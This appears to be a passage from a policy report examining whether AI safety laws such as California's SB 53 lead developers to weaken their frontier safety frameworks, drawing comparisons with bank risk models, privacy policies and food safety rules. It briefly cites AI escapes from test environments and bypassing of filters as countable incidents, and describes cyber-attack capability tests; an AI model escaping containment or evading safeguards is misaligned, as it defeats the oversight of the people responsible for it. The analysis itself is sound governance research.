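Other evidence supports his dates. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, recalls early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Thomas also says that many staff could see near-final drafts for at least three months before publication. The idea was therefore older than SB 53's rules on frameworks, but some of the drafting happened after Newsom signed the law. Even if the law didn't prompt the revision, it could have influenced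 the details or the decision to keep the voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks Anthropic broke a promise. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even when it was tempted to break them. Some also told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Habryka had long predicted that the company would weaken this standard before it had to meet it. He still thinks Anthropic was right to drop the old policy, as long as people hold the company accountable.

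Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it would pause unilaterally. But he says he always expected the first policy to change, and points out that his early writing on such policies allowed for exceptions if other developers rushed ahead. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky himself was consistent, and says his complaint is with other Anthropic staff.

Another commenter argued that if the prospect of a pause puts pressure on staff to misrepresent the danger, the company may not be fit to govern itself. In this view, removing the pause takes away the protection but leaves the commercial pressure in place. Karnofsky replied that he meant psychological pressure, like people's ordinary reluctance to admit mistakes, not pressure from executives. If he is right, a company's judgement can become biased without anyone giving an improper order, which would make the problem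 hard for a regulator to detect.

The critics' account also suggests a different link between promises and the law. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Anthropic and its staff used these commitments to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to stricter regulation. If so, the threat of regulation encouraged strong promises in 2023, and Anthropic had less to lose by weakening them once the threat had faded. Thomas disagrees about the motive, saying the aim was to show that such commitments worked so that they would be easier to write into law. On either account, a company would have less reason to keep a strict voluntary policy when strict regulation looked unlikely, which is nearly the opposite of the incentive argument.

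### Competition, capabilities and other causes

Anthropic gave three reasons for version 3.0. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Fear of lawsuits was not among them, but a company with that fear would be unlikely to announce it.

Competition is the best-supported explanation for the end of the pause commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had changed the policy to remain competitive. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. But competition doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI kept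 their low thresholds for biological weapons, which require them to run filters that annoy some customers.

Some readers suspected that pressure from the Pentagon led to the revision. On the day Anthropic published version 3.0, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end a $200 million contract unless the company rolled back its safeguards. A source told the broadcaster KRDO that the two events were unrelated. Thomas's dates support this account. Staff had discussed the revision for a year, so it can't have been a response to that week's ultimatum.

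**Rapid progress in AI** helps explain the timing. Anthropic dropped its lower threshold for AI research two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it. Chris Painter of METR thought Anthropic was resorting to triage because methods for assessing and reducing risk could not keep up with the models. Still, Karnofsky had begun arguing for the change a year earlier, so he foresaw the problem before any model was that close. Progress also strengthens every other cause, because a developer has to do little to keep a promise until a model is about to trigger it.

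**Unattainable security standards** explain why Anthropic turned protection against states into a recommendation for the whole industry. They may also explain why it exempted sophisticated insiders from its security standard in May 2025. Karnofsky says that some people at Anthropic had thought the standard covered such insiders, but he considers protection against them unrealistic in the time available. Unattainable security standards don't explain why OpenAI dropped its threshold for persuasion, because keeping it didn't require a breakthrough in computer security.

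Better knowledge of the risks accounts for many of the clearer thresholds. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but by the time such trials end, developers have already released more powerful models. A company in this position has good reason to rewrite its thresholds.

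In Zhu's data, companies weakened 75 percent of the existing promises that they changed. Learning alone could explain this imbalance if the first frameworks were too ambitious, as Karnofsky believes, because honest revisions would then mostly weaken them.

The political climate explains less. Anthropic complained that safety had made little progress at the federal level and that governments cared more about competitiveness. Yet California and New York passed laws over the same period, and the European duties began to apply. A company that wanted strict rules for everyone could reasonably be disappointed with these laws, but the legal risk of breaking a published promise was rising.

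### Three revisions that the law probably shaped

Microsoft made the clearest change for legal reasons. In its first framework, it promised to discuss improvements to the document every six months. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, it changed this to at least every twelve months. Zhu quotes Microsoft's explanation: "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU Code both require a review once a year, half as often as Microsoft had originally promised.

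This promise is minor, and missing a discussion would probably harm nobody, but the example shows how a legal minimum can lead a stricter company to weaken its commitments. Before the law, six months was as reasonable a choice as twelve. Afterwards, a company that kept the six-month interval would have been legally required to do more than its competitors, with no obvious benefit.

xAI's changes are harder to interpret. On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, it published a revised document under a new name, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. Zhu found that xAI had strengthened three existing promises, weakened one and added five. If companies loosen their frameworks just before they become enforceable, xAI should have done the opposite.

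Six months later, xAI did loosen its framework. It removed its numerical honesty limit and now judges whether each "systemic risk" is acceptable, a standard that would be harder for a regulator to enforce. "Systemic risk" is a term from European law, and xAI made the change about a month before the Commission could start enforcing that law. But the old limit was so generous that xAI had little reason to fear it, and xAI may have just copied the language regulators use. Zhu found no published explanation for the revision.

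If Anthropic raised its capability tiers as soon as California could enforce them, this would be the best evidence for the incentive argument, but the public record doesn't show whether it did. Anthropic revised the tiers for all four risk categories in its compliance framework on 2 March 2026, two months after SB 53 took effect. According to its list of changes, the aim was to "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments", and Anthropic had introduced early tiers for manipulation. The list doesn't show whether the other tiers went up or down, and Zhu could not find the earlier versions on the portal that hosts the document.

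The later changes to that document suggest another cause. Anthropic rewrote its voluntary threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026 and revised the compliance version on 8 June. It raised its voluntary threshold for AI research on 8 July and changed the compliance version on 24 July. Both times, the legally binding text followed the voluntary policy by about two weeks, which suggests that Anthropic's safety staff decided where to set the thresholds, though lawyers could have taken part from the start. Although the 24 July change came only nine days before European enforcement began, Anthropic's models were then close to the AI research threshold, which gave the company a reason to reconsider it regardless of the law.

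### Does the law only write down what companies already do?

If SB 53 mostly repeats existing practice, it may have had little effect in either direction. According to Wiener's press release, the law codifies voluntary commitments that the main developers had already made. Anthropic likewise wrote that it formalises "achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". The group adds that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

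CSIS describes the rules as the result of "a complex coevolution between governments and companies". Companies wrote frameworks, legislators copied the idea, and companies then revised their frameworks to fit the laws. Similarities between a law and a framework therefore don't show which influenced the other.

The prospect of regulation could also discourage strong promises before any law exists. Karnofsky observes that legislators find it much easier to require something that developers already do, and he hopes companies will adopt good practices so that regulators can make them compulsory. But a company that dislikes regulation could avoid a safeguard because it doesn't want that safeguard to become law. No developer has admitted to this, and Anthropic's filters show that at least one was willing to go first.

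Anthropic, by contrast, holds that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Zhu's results offer a partial test. Zhu checked whether a reader of a company's own account of a revision, such as an announcement or list of changes, could tell that a particular promise had changed and in which direction. Readers would have missed 60 percent of the important changes in revisions before 2026 and 67 percent in revisions since then.

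These figures don't prove that the law has failed, because they include documents that SB 53 probably doesn't govern. The main example is Anthropic's voluntary policy. In its account of version 3.0, which was more than 14,000 words long, the company didn't mention 27 of the 86 important changes, even in general terms. One of these was that it dropped its plan to keep a list of further dangerous abilities to investigate, which had included cyberattacks.

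Where the law does apply, Anthropic is partly right, because a developer can't secretly replace the text. But a company can justify a change, as SB 53 requires, without listing what it changed. In the March 2026 entry of its compliance framework, Anthropic announced that the tiers had changed, but a reader who had not saved the old text could not find out how. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every important change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the promise. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions to its voluntary policy, though not for version 3.0.

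### What a sound comparison would need

To isolate the effect of SB 53, a researcher would compare developers the law covers with similar developers it doesn't. The law would be the likelier cause if only the covered developers loosened their frameworks after January 2026, while competition or technical progress would be likelier if both groups loosened theirs equally.

In Zhu's data, companies weakened 78 percent of the existing promises they changed before January 2026, and a slightly smaller share, 72 percent, of those they changed afterwards. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of this size, and different companies revised their frameworks in the two periods. Zhu warns against drawing any conclusion about cause from so few revisions.

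Anthropic, Google and xAI revised their frameworks in both periods. Anthropic's voluntary policy can serve as a rough comparison because Anthropic designated a different document as its legal compliance framework. Google and xAI don't appear to have separate compliance frameworks. The table uses Zhu's counts for the revisions Zhu traced in full in each period.

| Framework | Share of changed promises weakened, before 2026 | Since 2026 | Change in percentage points |
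|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 17 of 23 (74%) | 6 of 16 (38%) | −36 |
| xAI | 19 of 32 (59%) | 24 of 34 (71%) | +11 |
| Anthropic, voluntary policy | 47 of 57 (82%) | 56 of 60 (93%) | +11 |

The usual method subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group the law covers, but the result depends on which company the researcher picks. With Google, it is −36 − 11 = −47, as if the law had made companies far less likely to weaken promises. With xAI, it is 11 − 11 = 0, as if the law had had no effect.

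Anthropic is also a poor comparison, because having a separate legal document may have affected what it wrote in its voluntary policy. The counts give every promise equal weight, whether it is Microsoft's less frequent discussions or Anthropic's pause. AI models did much of the coding under Zhu's direction, and no other human checked it independently.

Developers outside the laws would make a better comparison, but few of them are similar enough to the developers the laws cover. The Korean company Naver may be outside SB 53. In July 2026 it changed 15 of its existing promises and weakened 11 of them, which suggests that companies can loosen their frameworks without pressure from California. However, Naver had never revised its framework before, so there is no earlier rate to compare this with. Five of Zhu's twelve developers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia) have never published a revision.

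The design of SB 53 makes it hard to separate the law's effect from the effect of having more capable models. The law applies in full only to companies with high revenue and very large models, which are also the companies whose models are closest to dangerous thresholds. If a small developer leaves its framework unchanged, the reason may be that the law doesn't cover it or that none of its models is near a threshold.

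Comparing two documents from one company avoids that difficulty. OpenAI's two frameworks are the best available evidence that legal duties affect wording, because OpenAI kept the thresholds in its compliance framework but left out their clearest consequences. But this is only one company, and it wrote the compliance framework a year after the voluntary one, for European as well as Californian regulators. Anthropic's early versions are missing, so its documents can't be compared at the moment the law took effect.

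Changes around an effective date are easier to observe, but it is harder to tell whether the law caused them. Companies knew three months in advance when SB 53 would take effect, so cautious ones could have adjusted early and slow ones late. Developers also copy one another. If one loosens its framework for legal reasons and two others imitate it, a researcher would count three cases even though the law directly influenced only one.

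A developer might also leave the wording of its threshold unchanged but become more reluctant to find that a model has crossed it, as Karnofsky feared. Outsiders would need to see how companies reached their decisions to detect this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that few outsiders have assessed whether developers comply with their frameworks, partly because little information is public.

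Better evidence may come as the law settles. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. If the state demands more detail, researchers could see whether companies respond with higher thresholds. They could also follow a developer whose revenue passes $500 million, because it would become subject to the full law the next year while its competitors' legal position stayed the same.

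## What happened in other industries where firms wrote the rules they were held to?

AI safety laws are too new to show clearly whether they have this effect, but regulators in other industries have relied on companies' own rules and estimates for much longer. German banks understated the risk of their loans when their own estimates determined how much capital they had to hold. Privacy policies became longer and harder to read after new privacy laws, although firms that expected more scrutiny wrote more readable ones. Results were better in the food industry, where contamination and illness fell measurably after companies had to write their own safety plans.

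### Banks that estimated their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers don't repay. Under the Basel I agreement of 1988, regulators sorted loans into a few broad groups and required the same share of capital for every loan in a group. A loan to a risky company needed as much capital as a loan to a safe one, which encouraged banks to lend to risky companies at higher interest. The Basel II agreement, introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The regulators' formula turns that estimate into a capital requirement, so a bank that estimates a lower chance of default needs less capital.

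*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested whether this affected the estimates. It used Germany's credit register, which records loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted the new method, most of them large. Supervisors had to approve a model for each group of loans, so a bank moved its loans to the new rule in stages over several years. In the meantime, it also reported default estimates for loans still under the old rule, where the estimates had no effect on capital.

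Suppose a toolmaker borrows from two of these banks. Both estimate the chance that it will default next year, but only Bank A's loan is already under the new rule, so only Bank A saves capital by giving a low figure. Behn and colleagues found that estimates under the new rule were 22 to 29 percent lower for the same company in the same year. If Bank B put the chance at 1 percent, Bank A would typically put it between 0.71 and 0.78 percent.

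The lower estimates were also less accurate. The table shows averages for the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

| Loans | Estimated chance of default | Share that defaulted | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule (estimate doesn't affect capital) | 2.6% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| New rule (estimate determines capital) | 1.8% | 2.6% | 8.8% |

The banks charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew the real risk. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers had to infer interest rates from other records and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

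Banks understated default risk most on the loans where doing so most reduced the capital they had to hold. The regulators' formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so slightly lowering an already low risk estimate reduces required capital a lot. Defaults were almost ten times as common as banks had predicted among the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, and 1.2 times as common among the quarter with the highest. Chance could explain some of this difference, because the lowest quarter would include many estimates that were low by accident. But chance alone would make the highest estimates too high, and banks understated those too. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates for the same borrower than banks with plenty. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase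 of 76 percent.

American researchers found similar behaviour. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that, among banks that had lent to the same borrower through a joint loan, those with less capital reported lower risk. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2016) found that when a bank's capital fell, its trading losses exceeded its self-reported risk levels more often in the following quarter.

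The problem at the German banks was mainly in new loans, where supervisors had less to compare the estimates with. The estimate for an existing loan did not change significantly when the loan moved to the new rule, so the banks don't seem to have rewritten estimates that supervisors had already seen. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they think part of the problem may have a more innocent cause. When several banks compete for a customer, the one with the most optimistic model can offer the best terms and win the business, so it ends up with many borrowers it has misjudged. But the interest rates suggest that this doesn't fully explain the problem.

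#### What supervisors did about it

The European Central Bank (ECB) began a review of banks' models in 2016. *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and more than 5,800 deficiencies, about 30 percent of them serious. Some deficiencies came from unclear rules or different national readings of them. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, but estimated that its corrections would add about €275 billion to the risk-adjusted total from which regulators calculate required capital. At the basic requirement of 8 percent, banks would need roughly €22 billion of extra capital.

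The ECB also noticed that it mostly told banks to document, analyse and justify their approach where the rules left them free to design it, and was more likely to tell them to change it where the rules were specific. So even a supervisor with inspectors and legal powers tends to ask for better documentation when the rules contain nothing firmer to enforce. OpenAI's firmest commitments in its compliance framework are likewise about documentation.

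Fines played only a small part in correcting the models. Beyer and Kund, in *Severity over quantity*, studied 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 that ended with the supervisor imposing a higher capital requirement until the bank fixed its model. Together, these requirements made banks hold tens of billions of euros more capital, while all the ECB's fines up to the end of 2020 totaled €44.3 million. SB 53 gives no one a similar power to replace a developer's risk estimate with a more cautious one.

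Some banks, however, add a safety margin to their risk estimates without being told to. Beyer and Kund cite *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that a sizeable share of models don't understate risk. The largest of the German banks understated default risk less than the rest, but they may have had other ways to save capital.

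#### How far the comparison goes

German banks had to use a risk model internally for at least three years before supervisors would approve it, so regulators were attaching legal consequences to something the banks already did, as with AI frameworks. Once the models' estimates affected how much capital a bank had to hold, they became less reliable, while the interest rates the banks set for their own purposes still reflected the risk. This looks a little like an AI company's practice of keeping its frankest safety document separate from its legal one.

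But a bank can't rewrite the formula that turns risk into capital, so understating the risk was the main way to hold less capital. A developer in California controls both the test and the threshold, and can raise the threshold openly. The banking studies are therefore better evidence that companies will judge their own results leniently, as Karnofsky feared at Anthropic, than that they will publish high thresholds. They also show companies avoiding a requirement that is expensive to meet, like the safeguards in the earlier model, rather than a penalty for breaking a promise.

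### Privacy policies that became enforceable promises

Privacy policies are a closer legal parallel. A company writes its own, and the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken promise as deception. Solove and Hartzog (2016) describe the agency's privacy settlements as a de facto common law. A settlement can require a company to change its policy, set up a privacy programme or submit to independent assessments. If enforcement makes companies promise less, their policies should have become vaguer over time.

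The policies have become harder to read. Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, collected 56,416 different texts from 1996 to 2021, mostly from popular websites. Their average length roughly quadrupled after 2000, with large increases around the time of two new privacy laws, Europe's GDPR in 2018 and California's Consumer Privacy Act in 2020. Wagner also scored their readability with a standard formula based on sentence and word length, in which plain English scores above 60. The average fell from 37 in 2001 to 31 in 2021, about the level of the *Harvard Law Review*. *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020) found the same trend in a larger collection, where the median policy grew from 876 words in 2009 to 1,522 in 2019.

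Length and difficulty are poor measures of vagueness, though. A law that requires companies to explain more of their practices will make even an honest policy longer. And the sentence "We may share data with some partners" is easy to read, scoring about 91 on the formula Wagner used, but it commits a company to almost nothing. Wagner's findings on content are more relevant. The policies gave little specific information about security measures and described more sharing with unnamed third parties. Wagner concludes that recent laws have mostly produced longer policies describing more invasive practices, without much improvement in privacy.

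That fits the incentive argument, but it could also mean that companies started collecting more data and said so. The two studies track how privacy policies changed when new privacy laws took effect, not when the Federal Trade Commission enforced companies' promises more or less actively, so they can't show whether enforcement itself made American companies more evasive.

A study of German firms comes closer to testing enforcement, and its main result goes against the incentive argument. Ganglmair's *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* examines 585,329 policies that 75,683 firms posted between 2014 and 2021. It uses British enforcement records, among other data, to judge which industries could expect more attention from regulators. Firms that expected more scrutiny wrote more readable policies and did not disclose less. Firms whose regulators had more money also wrote more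 readable policies, although firms may respond to a better-funded regulator by disclosing less if compliance is costly enough.

The difference may lie in what the regulator was enforcing. The GDPR requires readable policies, so a firm that feared the regulator had a reason to write clearly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the promises a firm makes, so a firm can reduce its legal risk by promising less. SB 53 is closer to the FTC's approach because it sets no standard for clear wording.

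Customers also influence what companies promise. *Self Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2023) found that market forces shaped policies at least as much as outside guidelines did. Adult websites were much more likely than others to explain their practices clearly and limit the sharing of data, though none claimed any privacy certification. Cloud-computing companies were particularly likely to follow strict security standards. Both groups of customers had obvious reasons to care. A business that buys access to a chatbot may well care about the security of its own data, but it has less reason to check when the developer would add safeguards against biological weapons, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

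Privacy policies also determine who may change the rules later. *Incomplete Contracts and Future Data Usage* (Frankenreiter, Gillis and Svirsky, 2022) argues that this function is important and often overlooked. A policy can describe modest data collection while leaving the company free to use the data in new ways later. A comparison of two companies' current practices alone would miss this, as a comparison of AI thresholds alone would miss a developer's freedom to revise them.

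### Food companies that had to write safety plans

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) define management-based regulation as rules that require a company to plan how it will meet a public goal but let it choose the methods. SB 53 fits this description well. Their paper, *Management-Based Regulation*, uses cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection to show that the approach can be effective. They also warn that regulators have to step in at several stages of production, and that "good management" is an ambiguous standard. Evidence on results was scarce for a long time, and Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies* (2006) still found relatively few empirical studies.

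Food safety has some of the clearest measurements. American rules require many producers to write a hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) plan. The producer lists what could make its food dangerous, finds the steps where it can prevent this, sets a limit for each step and keeps records. A juice maker, for example, might decide to heat every batch to a certain temperature for a certain time. If the records show that a batch stayed too cool, the company heats it again or throws it away. This resembles an AI framework with a threshold and a response, except that the company can tell with a thermometer whether it has crossed the threshold.

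The juice rule seems to have reduced illness. Minor and Parrett (2017) used national data on foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008 to compare changes over time with and without the rule. They estimated that it prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favourably with its cost. Illnesses should not have fallen if companies had written plans that required nothing of them.

The record for meat and poultry is more mixed. The government published that rule in 1996 and phased it in between January 1998 and January 2000, according to *Changes in Salmonella Contamination in Meat and Poultry* (2020). A US Department of Agriculture (USDA) study measured success by the share of samples that tested positive for Salmonella. It attributed about a third of the improvement to regulations on how plants operate and about two-thirds to steps managers chose themselves. In about a quarter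 of plants, the regulations accounted for at least half of the control over contamination. So the rules helped, but many companies had their own reasons to do better, such as demanding customers or fear of an outbreak.

More than ten years of data did not settle whether the rule was protecting people from Salmonella infection, a common illness. WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness* describes how critics pointed out in 2010 that Salmonella in chickens had fallen by about 60 percent since the rule, while the rate of human infections had not changed. The regulator replied that other foods might have become more dangerous over the same period and hidden the benefit.

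Meat plants also had to meet a standard they did not write. FSIS, the agency that inspects meat and poultry, set its own limits on Salmonella to check whether each plant's plan was working. A plant with an undemanding plan could follow it perfectly and still fail the government's test. A court case over the meat processor Supreme Beef later weakened this check by reducing the agency's power to enforce its rules, according to a report from the Consumer Federation of America (CFA, 2015). Some of the progress under the meat rule may therefore be due to the government's limits rather than the plans that plants wrote themselves.

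Outsiders could also check the results, since anyone can buy a chicken and send it to a laboratory. *HACCP credited for reducing salmonella cases from chicken* (Anderson, 2012) reports that *Consumer Reports* found Salmonella in 14 percent of the supermarket chicken it tested in 2010. A year later, a laboratory working for a law firm found it in 19 of 100 chickens. Outsiders can test a released chatbot too, but usually not the version without filters or the models a company uses only internally.

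### Why failures are easier to count elsewhere

Researchers could tell whether banks and food companies were managing risk well because failures were common and there were many cases to compare, neither of which is true of AI frameworks.

| | Banks' risk models | Privacy policies | Food safety plans | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company decides | Its estimate of each borrower's risk | What it promises | How it controls hazards | Thresholds, tests and most safeguards |
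| What the regulator decides | How much capital each level of risk requires | In Europe, that policies must be readable; in the US, mainly that companies keep their word | For meat and poultry, limits on contamination | In California, which topics to cover; in Europe, also four risk categories and some security aims |
| Number of companies | 45 in the German study | 75,683 in the German study | Many separate plants | Twelve in Zhu's collection |
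| How often failures happen | 2 to 3 percent of loans default each year | Often, but outsiders may never notice | Often enough to measure by sampling | Catastrophes are too rare to give a reliable rate |
| Who checks | Supervisors approve and inspect models | Regulators pursue selected cases | Government inspectors take samples | In California, nobody routinely; in Illinois, outside auditors from 2028 |

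Suppose a bank estimates that 1 percent of its 1,000 borrowers will default within a year, and the true figure is 2 percent. It should expect 10 defaults but will see about 20, which a supervisor can notice within that year. Now suppose that twelve AI developers each put their yearly chance of causing a catastrophe at 0.1 percent, and the true figure is 1 percent. Their estimates are wrong by a factor of ten, while the bank's was wrong by a factor of two. Yet if the risks are independent, there is about a 55 percent chance that no catastrophe happens in the first five years (0.99 to the power of 60). If the developers were right, the chance would be about 94 percent. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that their estimates were right.

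Regulators can instead use more frequent events, such as escapes from test environments or successful attempts to bypass filters. These are somewhat like Salmonella on chicken, which matters because it sometimes makes people ill. But the dispute over chicken shows that a company can reduce contamination without a visible drop in illness, and nobody yet knows how closely small AI incidents track the risk of large ones.

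The banking evidence also suggests that inspectors alone would not be enough. Supervisors approved every German model in the study and still missed the understatement, partly because they looked at models one at a time and could not see the interest rates. The researchers found it only when they pooled all the loans. An official who reads one AI developer's risk report at a time would have the same difficulty and far less data.

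### The ratchet effect

A company may also hold back because good performance now raises what others expect of it later. Economists call this the ratchet effect. If a factory worker makes 120 parts in a month instead of the usual 100, the manager may make 120 the new target, so a worker who expects this has a reason to stop at 100. Similarly, a developer whose filters block 99 percent of dangerous requests might prefer to promise 95 percent, in case a regulator makes 99 percent the minimum and the next model is harder to protect.

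In meat regulation, improvements by companies could lead to stricter rules. FSIS based its criteria for E. coli on surveys of how contaminated carcasses were, so the industry's performance helped to set the standard. Anderson reports that the limit for Salmonella in chicken fell from 20 percent of carcasses to 7.5 percent in July 2011. Yet by the critics' own figures, most of the industry's progress came before the stricter limit, so the prospect of tougher rules didn't stop companies from improving, though it might have slowed them down.

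A single poultry plant had little to gain by holding back, because it barely affected the industry's average. A leading AI developer has much more influence over what regulators consider normal. Under the European Code's state-of-the-art requirement, one developer's new safeguard could raise the standard for every developer, including itself.

The developer's rivals would also have to meet a higher standard, so the ratchet would mostly discourage the developer from promising safeguards that are expensive for it or that it isn't sure it can maintain.

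## Which changes to the law would alter the incentive?

The most effective way to keep thresholds low would be for the law to set a minimum threshold and the safeguards that go with it, instead of leaving both to developers. Raising fines without setting such a minimum could lead developers to promise less. California's governor, the advocacy group ARI and several members of Congress have proposed minimum standards since August 2026, but none of these proposals has become law.

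### Larger fines

Raising SB 53's maximum fine from $1 million to, say, 3 percent of revenue would make developers more reluctant both to break their promises and to make them. In the earlier model, a fine as large as Europe's led the developer to publish the high threshold, because it could choose which promises it might be fined for breaking. If the law itself sets the low threshold, the developer can't save money by publishing a higher one. It has to either pay for safeguards or risk the fine, so a larger fine makes safeguards more likely.

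Even then, heavy fines could discourage a developer from promising more than the minimum. Suppose the law requires filters that block 95 percent of dangerous requests, and a developer's filters currently block 99 percent. The developer sees a 10 percent chance that its next model will be harder to protect and the rate will fall below 99 percent. If breaking a promise of 99 percent would mean a $600 million fine, making that promise has an expected cost of $60 million, so the developer promises 95 percent. With a $1 million fine, the expected cost is only $100,000.

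Lawmakers could therefore reserve the heaviest fines for breaches of the minimum. But developers' main reason to keep promises that go beyond the minimum would then be their reputation, as it was for all their safety promises before SB 53.

### Minimum thresholds set by the government

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI's August 2026 plan for federal law, would let developers keep writing their own frameworks, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for them and update these on a fixed cycle. The plan covers companies that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations. These companies would also have to state in their frameworks when they would stop developing or deploying a model.

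In the biological example, the regulator could require safeguards once a model gives more help than a search engine. A developer could still add them earlier, but it could no longer wait until a model can guide a novice through the whole process.

California may move in the same direction. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

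Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Even so, a new law might not take effect until 2028. Californian laws usually take effect the January after they pass, and an urgency clause, which is one way to speed this up, needs a two-thirds vote, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Moses also expects the federal government to resist any legally binding safety requirement.

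The effect of a minimum standard would depend on its wording. If California only required thresholds to be "appropriate", developers would keep most of the choice they have now. They would have much less if the standard specified a capability level and a safeguard.

Companies could also lobby for a high threshold in the law itself. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than a competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The public can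 at least follow lobbying over one law more easily than a dozen companies' revisions.

A legal minimum standard can also lead stricter companies to relax their own standards towards it. Microsoft, for example, halved the frequency of its framework reviews to match its legal obligations. This matters less for thresholds if the minimum is demanding.

### Common definitions

A regulator can't enforce a minimum threshold unless it can compare different companies' models and wording. Anterola and colleagues propose a method for doing this. For misuse, they translate each threshold into the harm a model would be expected to add in a year:

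added harm = (attacks × chance of success × damage per success, with the model) − (the same without it)

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 10 percent succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $100 million. With a new model's help, they attempt 1,200 and 15 percent succeed, which raises the total by $80 million to $180 million. If limiting access to vetted users cuts criminals' use of the model to a tenth, the added harm falls to $8 million. The added harm therefore depends on the developer's safeguards as well as on what the model can do.

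The real figures are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they guessed many of their other inputs. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. Vetting would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level to bring that harm below $1 billion.

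To decide when a model has crossed the minimum cyber threshold, they use a simulated 32-step attack on a company network rather than these estimates. A model crosses the threshold if it can complete the attack within a fixed computing budget. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten and Mythos Preview in six.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic's model did better on this test but crossed no threshold, because Anthropic's voluntary policy had none for cyberattacks. Anthropic restricted access to the model anyway, but a common legal minimum would have required both companies to act.

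A developer could evade this test by running it only a few times. Anterola and colleagues want to keep one lucky run from deciding the result, so they require a statistical lower estimate of the success rate to be above zero. But their estimate rises above zero after a single success, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing all ten attempts, but only an 8 percent chance of failing all fifty. The regulator would have to fix the number of attempts and the computing budget in advance, as Anterola and colleagues recommend.

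#### Comparing two thresholds for AI research

The paper compares two thresholds for AI research. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is progress at five times the 2024 pace for "several months", which the paper takes to mean three. Anthropic's April 2026 threshold is progress at double the normal pace, which the paper measures over a year. If AI normally improves by one point a month, the two thresholds compare as follows.

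| Threshold | Normal progress over the period | Progress at the threshold | Extra progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: double the pace for 12 months | 12 points | 24 points | 12 points |
| OpenAI: five times the pace for 3 months | 3 points | 15 points | 12 points |

OpenAI's threshold requires the same extra progress at a much faster pace, so reaching it probably takes more capable models. Anterola and colleagues choose this threshold as the common minimum because all three leading companies have in effect already accepted one at least that strict.

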